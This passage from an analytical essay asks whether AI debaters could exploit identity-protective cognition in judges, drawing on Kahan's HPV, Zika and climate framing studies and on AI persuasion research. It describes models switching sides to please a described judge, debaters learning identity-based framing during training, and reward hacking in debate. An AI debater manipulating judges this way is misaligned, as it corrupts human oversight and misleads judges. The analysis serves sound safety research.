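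In their fourth study, Campbell and Kay tested liberals on crime instead of conservatives on climate change. They found that supporters of gun control were also sceptical of a problem when its solution conflicted with their views. This result and the shift among egalitarian communitarians in the geoengineering experiment both suggest that AI debate judges on every political side are susceptible to this bias.

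Campbell and Kahan disagree about why the remedy matters. For Kahan, a person resists the evidence because accepting it could hurt his standing with people who share his values. Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership" and comes from a person's own beliefs. The two accounts usually predict the same thing, because people tend to share their group's view of regulation. They differ for someone who doesn't, such as a lifelong Democrat who privately thinks most regulation does harm. On Campbell's account, a free-market solution should make this person more willing to accept climate science. On Kahan's account, it should matter less, since his friends already accept that science and he can agree without risking their approval.

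Even a debater that only wants to win would choose its framing differently depending on which account is right. If Campbell is right, the debater needs to know what the judge thinks of the remedy, and details that make a messenger seem like one of the judge's own people should add little. If Kahan is right, those details matter a great deal. The vaccine experiment favours Kahan, because it changed the experts' apparent values while keeping the arguments the same. Both mechanisms may exist, and the climate experiments may mix them.

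### Identity or prior belief

People may judge a source by what they already believe, without protecting any identity. This objection to the experiment on who counts as an expert also applies to the ratings of the *Nature Science* excerpt.

The point can be made exact with a small made-up model. Let *p* be the probability a reader gives to climate change being a grave danger, and *r* the probability that the source is reliable, both before reading the report. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source reports a grave danger with probability *u*, whatever the truth is. If the report says that the danger is grave, Bayes' rule gives

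probability that the source is reliable = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *r*)*u*)

Suppose two readers start with *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, so they trust the source equally. One thinks the danger is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. After the same report, the first gives the source a 62% chance of being reliable, and the second gives it 29%. Both applied the same rule correctly, but they now disagree sharply about whether the source is reliable.

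So a difference in how two cultural groups rate the same study is weak evidence of identity-protective cognition. The groups held different beliefs beforehand, and in the model this is enough to produce a gap, including the 1.40 gap in the control row of the table above.

Prior beliefs about the climate probably don't explain the whole gap in how people rated the excerpt. The stories were assigned at random, so people with each prior belief should be spread about evenly across the three groups. If prior beliefs were the whole explanation, the gap would be about the same in each group. It was 1.72 after the pollution story and 1.20 after the geoengineering story, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, so something in the stories changed the ratings. Prior beliefs could still explain the remaining 1.20, which is more than twice the 0.52 difference between the stories.

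But random assignment shows only that the frame had an effect, not that the effect went through identity. The frame may have given people a reason to doubt the source. A sceptical reader who learns that scientists want stricter limits on industry may suspect that they would report a grave danger whether or not there was one. In the model, this suspicion raises *u*. If *u* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the sceptic's confidence in the source falls from 29% to 18%. If the scientists recommend geoengineering instead, he has no such suspicion and his confidence stays at 29%. The frame has changed his judgment of the source even though he wasn't protecting his standing with anybody.

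Kahan and colleagues told participants that the academy had no connection with the excerpt's authors, which made this explanation less likely but did not rule it out. A reader who sees climate scientists as one political faction might not care that the two groups were separate. He might also give the academy's endorsement of the findings less weight if its members seemed like campaigners, and more if they seemed like engineers. Egalitarian communitarians could do the reverse, for instance if they distrusted scientists who promoted new industrial technology. One of the four questions asked whether the authors were biased, but Kahan and colleagues report the four answers as a single score, so their results don't show whether suspicion accounts for the shift.

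*Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes an experiment on nanotechnology. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so most participants had no beliefs about it to defend. People with opposing worldviews held similar opinions when they had no information, but they divided after reading the same balanced information. Kahan concludes that a cultural predisposition, rather than a prior belief about the topic, determined how they interpreted the information.

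This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but weaker evidence against a broader one. People who had never heard of nanotechnology had heard of other new technologies, and those who think industry usually hides the dangers of its products have a relevant prior belief about the next product. Whether to call this a predisposition or a prior is partly a matter of terminology. The substantive question is whether people would still hold it if they had nothing to gain socially, and the nanotechnology experiment doesn't settle that.

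A better test would tell participants that a coin toss had decided which remedy they would read about. The remedy would then reveal nothing about what the scientists wanted, so a reader who was only drawing sensible inferences should ignore it. The experimenter could also ask beforehand what participants believed about the climate and each remedy, then compare people with the same beliefs but from different groups. If the remedy still moved their views in opposite directions, identity would explain the result much better than prior belief or suspicion of the scientists.

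When an AI debater attaches a remedy to a finding on its own initiative, the choice shows what the debater thinks will persuade. As with the coin toss, it gives no evidence about the motives of the researchers who made the finding, so a judge who understood this would have no reason to trust the finding more because of the remedy. If the effect in these experiments came mainly from reasonable inference about scientists, it should shrink in a debate, at least with careful judges. If it came from identity or from dislike of the remedy, it could persist, because a judge can know that a debater chose the remedy to please him and still find the conclusion easier to accept. No experiment has compared these cases, so the prediction is only an inference from the model.

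## Whether identity meaning can be attached to a neutral question

The experiments on congenial remedies used climate change and crime, which already divided people by group. On a neutral question, a person's group does not predict their answer. People may disagree, but hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians give each answer at similar rates. If a debater could give such a question an identity meaning during a debate, avoiding famous controversies would not prevent identity from influencing the judge's verdict.

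Neutral questions are the usual case, since cultural groups agree about far more risks than they fight over, as Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*. Americans don't split along cultural lines over medical X-rays, smoking or mad cow disease. The danger doesn't seem to decide which risks become divisive, because the same risk can divide one country and not another. Genetically modified food bitterly divides the French, while Americans buy it without noticing. Public fear crippled the American nuclear industry in the 1980s, while the French took pride in theirs.

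Kahan and colleagues compare two explanations for why some risks provoke conflict. The cause may be the nature of the risk or a country's long history with it, or a risk may become divisive when people meet it through "culturally antagonistic memes", inflammatory arguments that one group uses to stigmatise another. A debater can do little in a few minutes to change whether a risk is divisive if the first explanation is right, but it may be able to do a good deal if exposure to the wrong arguments is enough.

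### The HPV vaccine experiment

The vaccine experiment with the invented experts resembles a debate more than the climate experiments do, because participants read two opposing arguments side by side. Kahan, Braman and colleagues ran it in April and August 2007 with 1,538 American adults (*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, 2008). Everyone first read that some public health experts favoured vaccinating all girls by the age of 12 and that others opposed it. Then 254 people went straight to the questions, 252 read an argument for each side with no source, and 1,032 read the same two arguments with an invented expert above each.

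The argument in favour was that nearly half of sexually active Americans catch HPV, that the vaccine protects against the strains behind 70% of the cancers, and that regulators had certified it as safe. The argument against was that cervical cancer makes up less than 1% of American cancer cases, that the vaccine does not protect against the remaining strains, and that vaccinated girls would feel protected and so have more sex and use condoms less. Participants then answered seven questions about the vaccine, which the researchers combined into a four-point scale. A higher score meant a person saw more risk relative to benefit.

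There were four experts, one for each combination of the two worldview scales. All were white men, so that reactions to race or sex would not be mixed up with reactions to values. The researchers matched experts with arguments at random, which gave 12 possible pairings. They then placed every participant and every expert on a map whose axes were the two scales, and calculated

cultural affinity = distance to the expert in favour − distance to the expert against

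A higher affinity score means the participant's values are closer to those of the expert who opposes the vaccine. After allowing for the participant's own worldview, each extra point of affinity raised perceived risk by 0.19 on the four-point scale (standard error 0.07).

The table gives the paper's estimates for a fairly typical member of each group, one standard deviation from the average on both scales.

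| What participants read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each argument from the expert one would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts equally close to the participant | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Experts swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

The two groups were close together when they had no arguments to read. A balanced pair of arguments made both groups more worried, but hierarchical individualists much more so, and the gap more than tripled. The gap was widest under the expected pairing of experts and almost vanished under the swapped one. Kahan's other accounts describe the result of the swapped pairing in two ways, either that polarization disappeared or that the groups switched positions. These estimates support the first, milder description.

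The other two combinations of worldview showed a similar pattern when the arguments came from experts. Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists were 0.62 apart under the expected pairing and 0.04 apart, in the opposite direction, when the experts were swapped. Arguments without a source did not significantly widen the gap between them.

The last three rows of the table are predictions from a regression fitted to all 12 pairings. The regression assumes that affinity has the same effect on everybody, so it cannot show whether one group responds more than another to a sympathetic expert. The first two rows come from an earlier wave of the survey, so it is safer to compare the expert rows with each other than with the row for arguments with no source. The 0.67-point difference between the expected and the swapped pairing is well supported.

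The experiment is weaker evidence about a truly neutral question, because even among people who read no arguments, those who scored higher on hierarchy saw somewhat more risk in the vaccine. Texas had recently tried to make the vaccine compulsory, and some participants had presumably seen the news. The arguments also carried identity meaning of their own. For example, the warning that the vaccine will make girls promiscuous is a claim about consequences, but people with traditional views of sex can also recognize from it which side is theirs. So the experiment shows that a short exchange can greatly enlarge a slight division, but not that it can create one.

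### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B, like HPV, is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, in its case liver cancer. Kahan's main evidence that the dispute over the HPV vaccine was avoidable is that American states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with almost no argument. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that national hepatitis B vaccination coverage stayed above 90% while state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

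Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, attribute the difference to the way each vaccine reached the public. Normally the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends a vaccine, and state public health boards then add it to the list required for school. Legislatures have already delegated that power to the boards, so interest groups have little reason to campaign publicly over the decision. Most parents first hear of the vaccine from a paediatrician they chose themselves. Paediatricians of every political outlook largely agree about vaccines, so parents of every outlook get much the same advice.

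Merck, which made the HPV vaccine, instead asked the Food and Drug Administration for fast-track approval. This was available only for women, because cervical cancer was the danger serious enough to justify it. So Americans first heard of the vaccine as one meant only for young girls, against a sexually transmitted disease, and magazines ran headlines about promiscuity. Merck also campaigned for state laws to make the vaccine compulsory. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, which predictably put off religious conservatives.

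Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was well regarded by the religious right. Perry ordered that Texas schoolgirls get the vaccine. Kahan and Landrum suggest that Merck may have hoped his credibility would win over religious conservatives, which would make him a matched messenger. But journalists discovered the contributions, and the legislature overturned the order before any girl was vaccinated under it. Groups on the religious right had earlier promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as it was not compulsory.

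According to Kahan and Landrum, Merck was probably in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline had a competing vaccine on the way. Regulators approved Merck's vaccine for boys in 2009, so waiting until then would have taken about three years and removed the "girls only" label. Rhode Island added the HPV vaccine to its school list through the ordinary administrative process in 2015, so the process could still work after the controversy.

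This is a plausible account of how a medical question became a partisan one, but it rests on comparing two cases that also differed in other ways. Mothers often pass hepatitis B to their babies at birth, so its vaccine is easier to think of as protection for infants than as preparation for sex. The two vaccines were also introduced further apart than Kahan and Landrum suggest. They put the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine in the late 1990s, but HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) dates the federal recommendation for all newborns to 1991. That leaves some 15 years between the two vaccines, and American politics and news media changed a good deal in that time.

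The later history of hepatitis B supports Kahan's view that no question is neutral by nature. In July 2023 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has since become health secretary, claimed on Joe Rogan's podcast that people caught hepatitis B from shared needles, prostitutes or compulsive homosexual behaviour. According to PhillyVoice's *Newborn vaccination against hepatitis B declined* (2026), a study of more than 12 million births found that the share of newborns vaccinated peaked at 83.5% in February 2023 and had fallen to 73.2% by August 2025. HealthDay gives 65.6% for June 2026. The study's researchers name no single cause but mention the wider argument about childhood vaccines since the pandemic.

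In December 2025 a federal committee whose members Kennedy had appointed voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B shot for newborns whose mothers test negative. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) reported at the time that only 9% of parents said they had skipped or delayed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although public overwhelmingly supports hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn*, based on a survey from the same weeks, also reported differences between the parties. The question was no longer entirely neutral, but it was still far less divisive than climate change.

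Opinion about childhood vaccines in general has divided more visibly by party. Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, finds support lower than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. According to Gallup figures reported in WWNR Radio's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds*, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, including those who leaned towards each party, called childhood vaccination extremely important in 2001. In October 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats still did, compared with 27% of Republicans.

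Childhood vaccination stopped being a neutral question only after many years, a pandemic and the efforts of nationally famous people. Some of the partisan gap may also come from people changing party instead of changing their minds, and its size depends on what pollsters ask. In Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026), 92% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans called vaccines such as the one for measles safe for children, and these figures had barely moved since 2020. CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides* reports a much larger change on policy, with Republican support for requiring the measles vaccine in schools falling from 79% in 2019 to 52%. Some Republicans seem to have turned against mandates while still believing the vaccine is safe, so a debate about safety might stay neutral for longer than one about mandates.

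### The Zika experiment

In 2016, Kahan and colleagues chose the Zika virus to observe a risk acquiring a cultural meaning under controlled conditions. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause babies to be born with abnormally small heads. Months of polling had found no meaningful division over it by ideology or religion. But opponents of immigration had begun writing that migrants were bringing it into the United States, and climate activists that warming would spread the mosquitoes.

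The researchers showed 2,400 American adults one of three news stories, assigned at random. All three contained the same true information from the CDC about the epidemic in Brazil, the danger to babies, and how long couples should wait after possible exposure before having unprotected sex or trying to conceive. The stories differed in how they opened:

- The public health story had the headline "Public Impact of Zika Grows".
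- The global warming story added Zika to a list of harms from climate change, such as flooding and drought. It quoted an invented group called Save our Planet.
- The immigration story added Zika to a list of harms from "the flood of illegal immigrants", such as crime and the cost of welfare. It quoted an invented group called Protect America's Borders.

Participants rated how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States and how worried they were that it would reach the place where they lived. The researchers combined the two ratings into one measure of concern, and the table shows its average for two groups, in standard deviations. The figures in the immigration row are the averages after the global warming story plus the changes that the researchers report.

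| News story | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | More concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.20 | +0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.45 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | +0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.75 |
| Immigration | +0.16 | −0.06 | Hierarchical individualists, by about 0.2 |

A few paragraphs at the top of a news story reversed which group was more afraid of a virus. Hierarchical individualists' concern was 0.65 higher after the immigration story than after the global warming story, about four times the 0.17 shift in the geoengineering experiment. This fits the idea that people are easier to influence on a question they haven't yet formed a view about.

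The public health story is the closest to neutral, so it is the natural baseline for a debater arguing that Zika is dangerous. With a hierarchical individualist as judge, the immigration story would gain 0.36 over that baseline. If the rating determined the verdict and the group were evenly split beforehand, that would change about 14 verdicts in 100. With an egalitarian communitarian as judge, the global warming story would gain nothing, though perhaps only because that group was already the most concerned. The losses from an unwelcome association were more consistent across the groups, at 0.29 for hierarchical individualists and 0.31 for egalitarian communitarians. A debater might therefore do better by tying the opponent's answer to something the judge's group dislikes than by making its own answer attractive.

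The experiment has a weakness as evidence about a neutral question, because the two groups were 0.45 apart even after the public health story. The researchers had assumed little or no gap here in their predictions, though they thought one was possible because communitarians tend to value public health programmes more than individualists do. So although Zika was neutral in national polls, it was not quite neutral in the experiment.

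The introductions also made a factual claim in addition to conveying cultural meaning. They said that warming or immigration would spread the virus to the United States, and the questions were about the risk there. The warming story therefore gave people who believe the planet is warming a reason to worry that it didn't give people who doubt it. Every story had the same health information, but the evidence as a whole differed, so the global warming and immigration stories fall outside the strict definition of identity-affirming framing.

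The answers about Zika itself are harder to explain by ordinary inference. Participants judged 16 statements about the virus, some true and some false. Those who had read the global warming or immigration story scored on average 0.12 standard deviations lower than those who had read the public health story. The researchers then took false statements that a frightened person might accept and tested whether people accepted them more often when fear of Zika suited their group. Among hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians with average science comprehension, the effect on three of these statements was 3 or 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Among those one standard deviation above average, it was between 21 and 27 points.

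One of these statements was that an infected person always shows noticeable symptoms soon afterwards. Neither warming nor immigration has any bearing on symptoms, so a sensible reader had no reason to answer differently after one story than after another. The mistake could be dangerous, because a man without symptoms would think he couldn't infect his partner. The answers to this statement are the best evidence in the experiment that the association did more than give readers a reason to answer differently. They also suggest that choosing judges for their ability would not protect neutral questions, though the test measured general science comprehension and the judges in a real debate might know the subject well.

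Kahan and colleagues consider whether participants simply took their cue from a campaigning group they liked or disliked, without any threat to their identity. They doubt it, because the effect was strongest in the people best able to think the evidence through, and because ordinary left-right political outlook did not reproduce the results. They admit that neither point is decisive.

The stories had no effect on support for policies against Zika, such as funding the CDC or developing a vaccine. Nearly everyone already supported these policies, so the scale left little room for movement. Kahan and colleagues think that repeated exposure would eventually change policy views too. They may be right, but their experiment didn't test this, since it gave each person only one story. A debater might likewise change how a judge feels about an answer without changing the judge's decision.

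### Information without an association

In the Zika experiment, the researchers supplied the association. The nanotechnology experiment, which Kahan and his collaborators published in 2009, suggests that people sometimes supply it themselves. Participants who knew little about nanotechnology still divided by worldview after reading balanced information, presumably because they recognised it as a new industrial technology with possible dangers and reacted as people like them usually do.

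If so, a debater doesn't always need to add a frame. An honest presentation of both sides can divide judges on such a question, and the debater arguing against the technology would get some unearned help from an egalitarian judge. But a question that divides people in an experiment may not divide the public. Eight years later, Kahan and colleagues included nanotechnology in consumer products among the risks that no large American group was strongly objecting to.

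### Could a debater do this to any question?

To give a question an identity meaning, a debater needs an association to use, and the judge has to take it in, believe it, and find it relevant to the choice between the two answers. These cases do not show that all of this is possible for every question.

Availability is the easiest condition to meet for questions about risk. The Zika stories linked the virus to existing disputes over climate and immigration through claims that were true or plausible, since mosquitoes do follow warmth and travellers do carry disease. A capable AI system could probably find such a link for many questions about health, money or technology, but finding one would be much harder for a question about the melting point of a metal. Kahan and colleagues also expect little effect where every group already holds the same settled view. Smoking is a neutral question in this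 sense, and a debater who tried to turn its dangers into a left-right issue would be working against decades of agreement. Judges in AI debate will often have no settled view to protect them, because they will face questions they have never thought about.

The association must also be believable, which is harder for a debater than for a newspaper. Participants in the Zika experiment read what looked like an ordinary news report, whereas a judge knows that each debater is trying to win. Kahan and colleagues raise this problem in the HPV paper. They think that if public health officials tried to reduce polarization by arranging for experts to argue against type, it would probably backfire. People who suspect manipulation may take it as a sign that the position being promoted is the weaker one, which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls the "Orwell effect". Kahan and colleagues think roughly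 this happened to Perry, whose support for the vaccine looked like a sign that conservatives could accept it until people learned about the money.

A judge who distrusts the debater may still accept the association. He can know that the debater mentions immigration in order to win, and also know that immigration is a real political dispute in which the judge has a side. Distrust should weaken the association most when it depends on the debater's word, for example when the debater vouches for the values of an expert the judge has never heard of.

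The judge also has to notice the association, or at least take it in. The experimenters made theirs hard to miss, using headlines, opening paragraphs, photographs and lists of book titles. A debater limited to a fixed number of short statements has to use some of them for the association instead of evidence. The association may have no effect if it is too faint, and the judge may see it as a trick if it is too heavy. No experiment here varied how prominent the association was, so nobody knows how much room there is between too faint and too heavy.

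The hardest condition to meet is relevance to the verdict. An association helps a debater only if it favours one answer over the other and the evidence leaves the judge some freedom to choose. Suppose the question is whether an old bridge can safely carry heavy lorries for another ten years. Inspectors have measured the corrosion, but engineers disagree about how fast it will spread. Most of the lorries come from a local quarry. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe can describe closing it as a check on a company that wears out public roads for private profit. The opponent can describe the bridge as one more thing officials want to shut down while local people are trying to earn a living.

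Both associations are believable and easy to find, and a sentence is enough to convey either. They support opposite answers to the question. The engineering evidence is uncertain, so a judge can accept either answer without feeling foolish. All the conditions seem to hold, and the experiments give some reason to expect an effect, though perhaps a small one. The remark about the quarry might also be evidence, because any reader should take it into account if the quarry paid for one of the inspections.

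Suppose two debaters disagree about what 47 times 83 is. One says 3,901, and the other wrongly says 3,891. The second debater might claim that 3,901 is the figure used by a government agency the judge despises. The judge might believe this and even be annoyed by it. But he can check in a few seconds that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and 47 times 3 is 141, which add up to 3,901, and his standing with his friends doesn't make a different answer available to him.

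In the model of a judge who discounts evidence, if the engineering evidence favours the right answer by a ratio of 4, a judge who starts at even odds and credits only a quarter of its strength ends up 59% confident in that answer, as before. A worked multiplication might favour the right answer by a million to one. With the same discount, the odds become 1,000,000^0.25, or about 32 to 1, and the judge ends up 97% confident. Identity would change his verdict only if it made him ignore the calculation almost completely.

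Arithmetic is safe from identity meaning only while the judge can check it and accepts the numbers that go into it. To answer "By what percentage did crime fall?", someone has to choose the years and the kinds of crime, and a debater can attach an identity meaning to that choice. If a calculation runs to 40 pages and the judge can't follow it, he has to decide whom to trust, and he may give some weight to whether an expert seems to share his values. Debate is meant to help by having an opponent point to the one wrong line, which the judge can check for himself.

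So the claim that identity meaning can be attached to any neutral question fails. It is plausible for questions on which judges have no settled opinion, the evidence is open to interpretation, and there is a closely related, active political dispute. Many of the questions for which people would want AI debate, such as whether a new drug or a planned power line is safe, may well meet these conditions. No experiment has measured what share of them do.

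### How long such a meaning lasts

Participants in the HPV and Zika experiments answered questions immediately after reading, and neither research team followed up to see whether the effect lasted. Kahan and colleagues expect repetition to strengthen it, but they also note that their Zika stories would probably have had little effect on people who had already heard such arguments many times. An identity meaning might therefore fade quickly after one exposure but become almost permanent after many. Kahan and Landrum still described deep public ambivalence about the HPV vaccine a decade after its approval, but American media and politicians had kept repeating the associations, so it is unclear whether the meaning would have lasted without repetition.

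A debater needs the meaning to last only until the judge decides, but its duration matters more to whoever runs the debates. If the same people judge hundreds of debates about power lines, and the debaters keep linking power lines to the same political quarrel, the judges may come to the next debate already divided. A model trained to predict their verdicts may learn the association too. An experimenter could fairly easily test whether the effect on human judges lasts, by giving them a neutral question with and without an attached meaning and asking them a related question a month later without any frame.

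## Whether AI debaters would find and use such framing

In the experiments on climate change, vaccines and Zika, researchers designed the frames and decided who would read them. An AI debater would need some idea of the judge's identity and would have to write a suitable frame itself. The frame would also have to win it more debates, because its training rewards winning. No published experiment appears to test all of this together, but there is evidence on each part.

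### Choosing a side to please the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a model trying to persuade someone keeps to its own opinion or adopts the one its listener probably holds. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times, then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent.

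For these questions, Carro and colleagues wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with the model. For example, when a model put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, its judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. They told each model that its goal was to convince the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend.

The four models rarely abandoned their earlier view without a description of the judge, but all of them did so much more often with one. The paper charts the rates without stating them in the text, but a paired test of each model's answers gives p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate. Expecting an opponent therefore did not reliably stop a model from siding with the judge.

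So models will use a description of the judge if someone supplies it and tells them to win. But choosing the side a judge prefers is sycophancy. Identity-affirming framing would make an unwelcome answer easier to accept, and this result doesn't show that models can do that. The descriptions also made the task easy. Telling a debater that the judge is vindictive almost tells it which answer he will prefer, but a debater that knew only his occupation would have to guess his values and then his reaction to a particular finding.

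A debater with an assigned side could please the judge only through its arguments. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters a description of the judge to use when writing their opening arguments, but the paper does not analyse whether those arguments appealed to the judge's values. The experiment also could not show whether such appeals worked, because the model that decided the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never saw the description and was told to stay objective.

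Rhetoric of any kind seems to have had little room to change the verdicts. When Haiku judged the same question 24 times, with different debaters and with the sides swapped, it picked the same answer 84.5% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no preference. If human judges are this consistent, choosing the side they favor would help a debater far more than framing, and a debater with an assigned side could compete only for the remaining verdicts.

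Models also won more often when they argued for the view they already held. Carro and colleagues take this to support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they did not measure Haiku's opinions, and it may simply have agreed with the other models on most of the questions.

### What a debater can learn about its judge

A debater will not always have a description of its judge, although experimenters have supplied one in some studies, including one of debates over COVID-19 claims. In consultancy, the judge's questions may reveal something about them, but in many debates the judge says nothing until the verdict.

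Language models seem to persuade people more when they can respond to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model tried to move the participant towards a given position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this contrasts sharply with the results of a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025). A silent judge is more like someone reading the message than someone in a conversation, so a debater may lose whatever part of the advantage comes from answering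 the listener's concerns.

The same experiments measured how much more persuasive a model became when it had information about the person it was talking to. In some conversations, the model saw the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained the model, or a second model that chose among its replies, on data that also included age, gender, education, ideology and party. Across all these methods, personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) and never more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 8.5 points without personalization, so personalization increased persuasion by about a twentieth.

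If knowing someone's politics let a model make an unwelcome position much easier to accept, some sign of it should have appeared in this test. But the test averaged over hundreds of issues, many of which probably had little to do with anyone's identity, and over people who already agreed with the position as well as people who did not. The small average effect could hide a larger one among people whose group opposed the position.

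If most of its judges share an outlook, a debater may learn to use identity-affirming framing without identifying any judge's values. A debater that happened to frame evidence to suit that outlook during training would win slightly more often, and training would reinforce the habit.

How much it would win depends on the mix of judges. In the geoengineering experiment, the frame gained 0.17 standard deviations with hierarchical individualists and lost 0.20 with egalitarian communitarians. Suppose that 80% of the judges are hierarchical individualists and the rest are egalitarian communitarians. The average gain is then

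0.8 × 0.17 − 0.2 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10

If the rating decided the verdict and the judges were otherwise evenly split, such framing would win about 4 more debates in 100. If the frame that pleases one group of judges puts off the other, debaters would gain nothing from it with an even mix of the two groups. Mixing the judges and telling debaters nothing about them would then remove most of the incentive.

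### Whether a model's frames persuade

Language models can write value-laden arguments. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models moved users' policy opinions and budget choices towards the models' side, even when this went against the users' own party. The models' biases appeared more in how they framed issues, such as in terms of security or fairness, than in which persuasion techniques they used. But these frames reflected the models' politics, and an identity-affirming frame has to fit the judge's politics, which may be the opposite.

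Hackenburg and colleagues tested something closer to this in 2025. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, another was to present a lot of facts and evidence, and a third was to use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own core moral values. Four others called for storytelling, the opinions of similar people, the rhetoric of parliamentary debates, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views. The last was to use any mixture of these strategies.

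The instruction to present facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction, although the psychologists Feinberg and Willer have called moral reframing effective across political divides in persuasion between people.

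Moral reframing's poor result is weaker evidence against identity-affirming framing than it looks, because the instructions changed the evidence as well as the frame. Models made more checkable claims when told to present facts than under any other instruction. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Moral reframing may have done badly because models wrote about values and left out facts. A test of identity-affirming framing would add the frame while keeping the claims the same, which none of the eight instructions did.

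The models often had to guess the listener's values too, and a model that guessed badly could easily do worse than one that did not try.

### AI against expert persuaders

Skilled human persuaders did not do better by relying on values either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved opinions on British policy questions, on a 100-point scale and relative to a non-political chat, and how much further the AI models moved them.

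| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses the AI's results from the later study with the coached debaters. These debaters included four world champions, and their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

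In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to values when they had a difficult partner or few facts. The AI models were all instructed to provide information, so the study does not show what an AI would gain by reframing.

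Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted average persuasion (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' message length and writing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over those debaters disappeared. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05).

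Information also persuaded people who disagreed. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. This would surprise someone who expected identity-protective cognition to block unwelcome facts. But the elite debaters chose the ten policy questions on which they expected to argue most persuasively, so the questions probably left out the positions that people hold most firmly as members of a group.

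In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Its instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven tactics they were asked about, including "identity labeling", an appeal to the kind of person the donor is. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who were convinced rated everything highly. This is another reason to doubt that judges could report whether framing had influenced them.

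None of these exchanges had an opponent to dispute the persuader's claims, and most were about policy opinions that have no correct answer. A judge's verdict may also depend on different things than an opinion rating does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, even though they are good at changing attitudes.

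### What training teaches a debater

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts could pick up a tactic nobody suggested. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines what models learn from this kind of training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains one AI model on another's verdicts. Reward hacking is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes to get a higher score without doing the task better.

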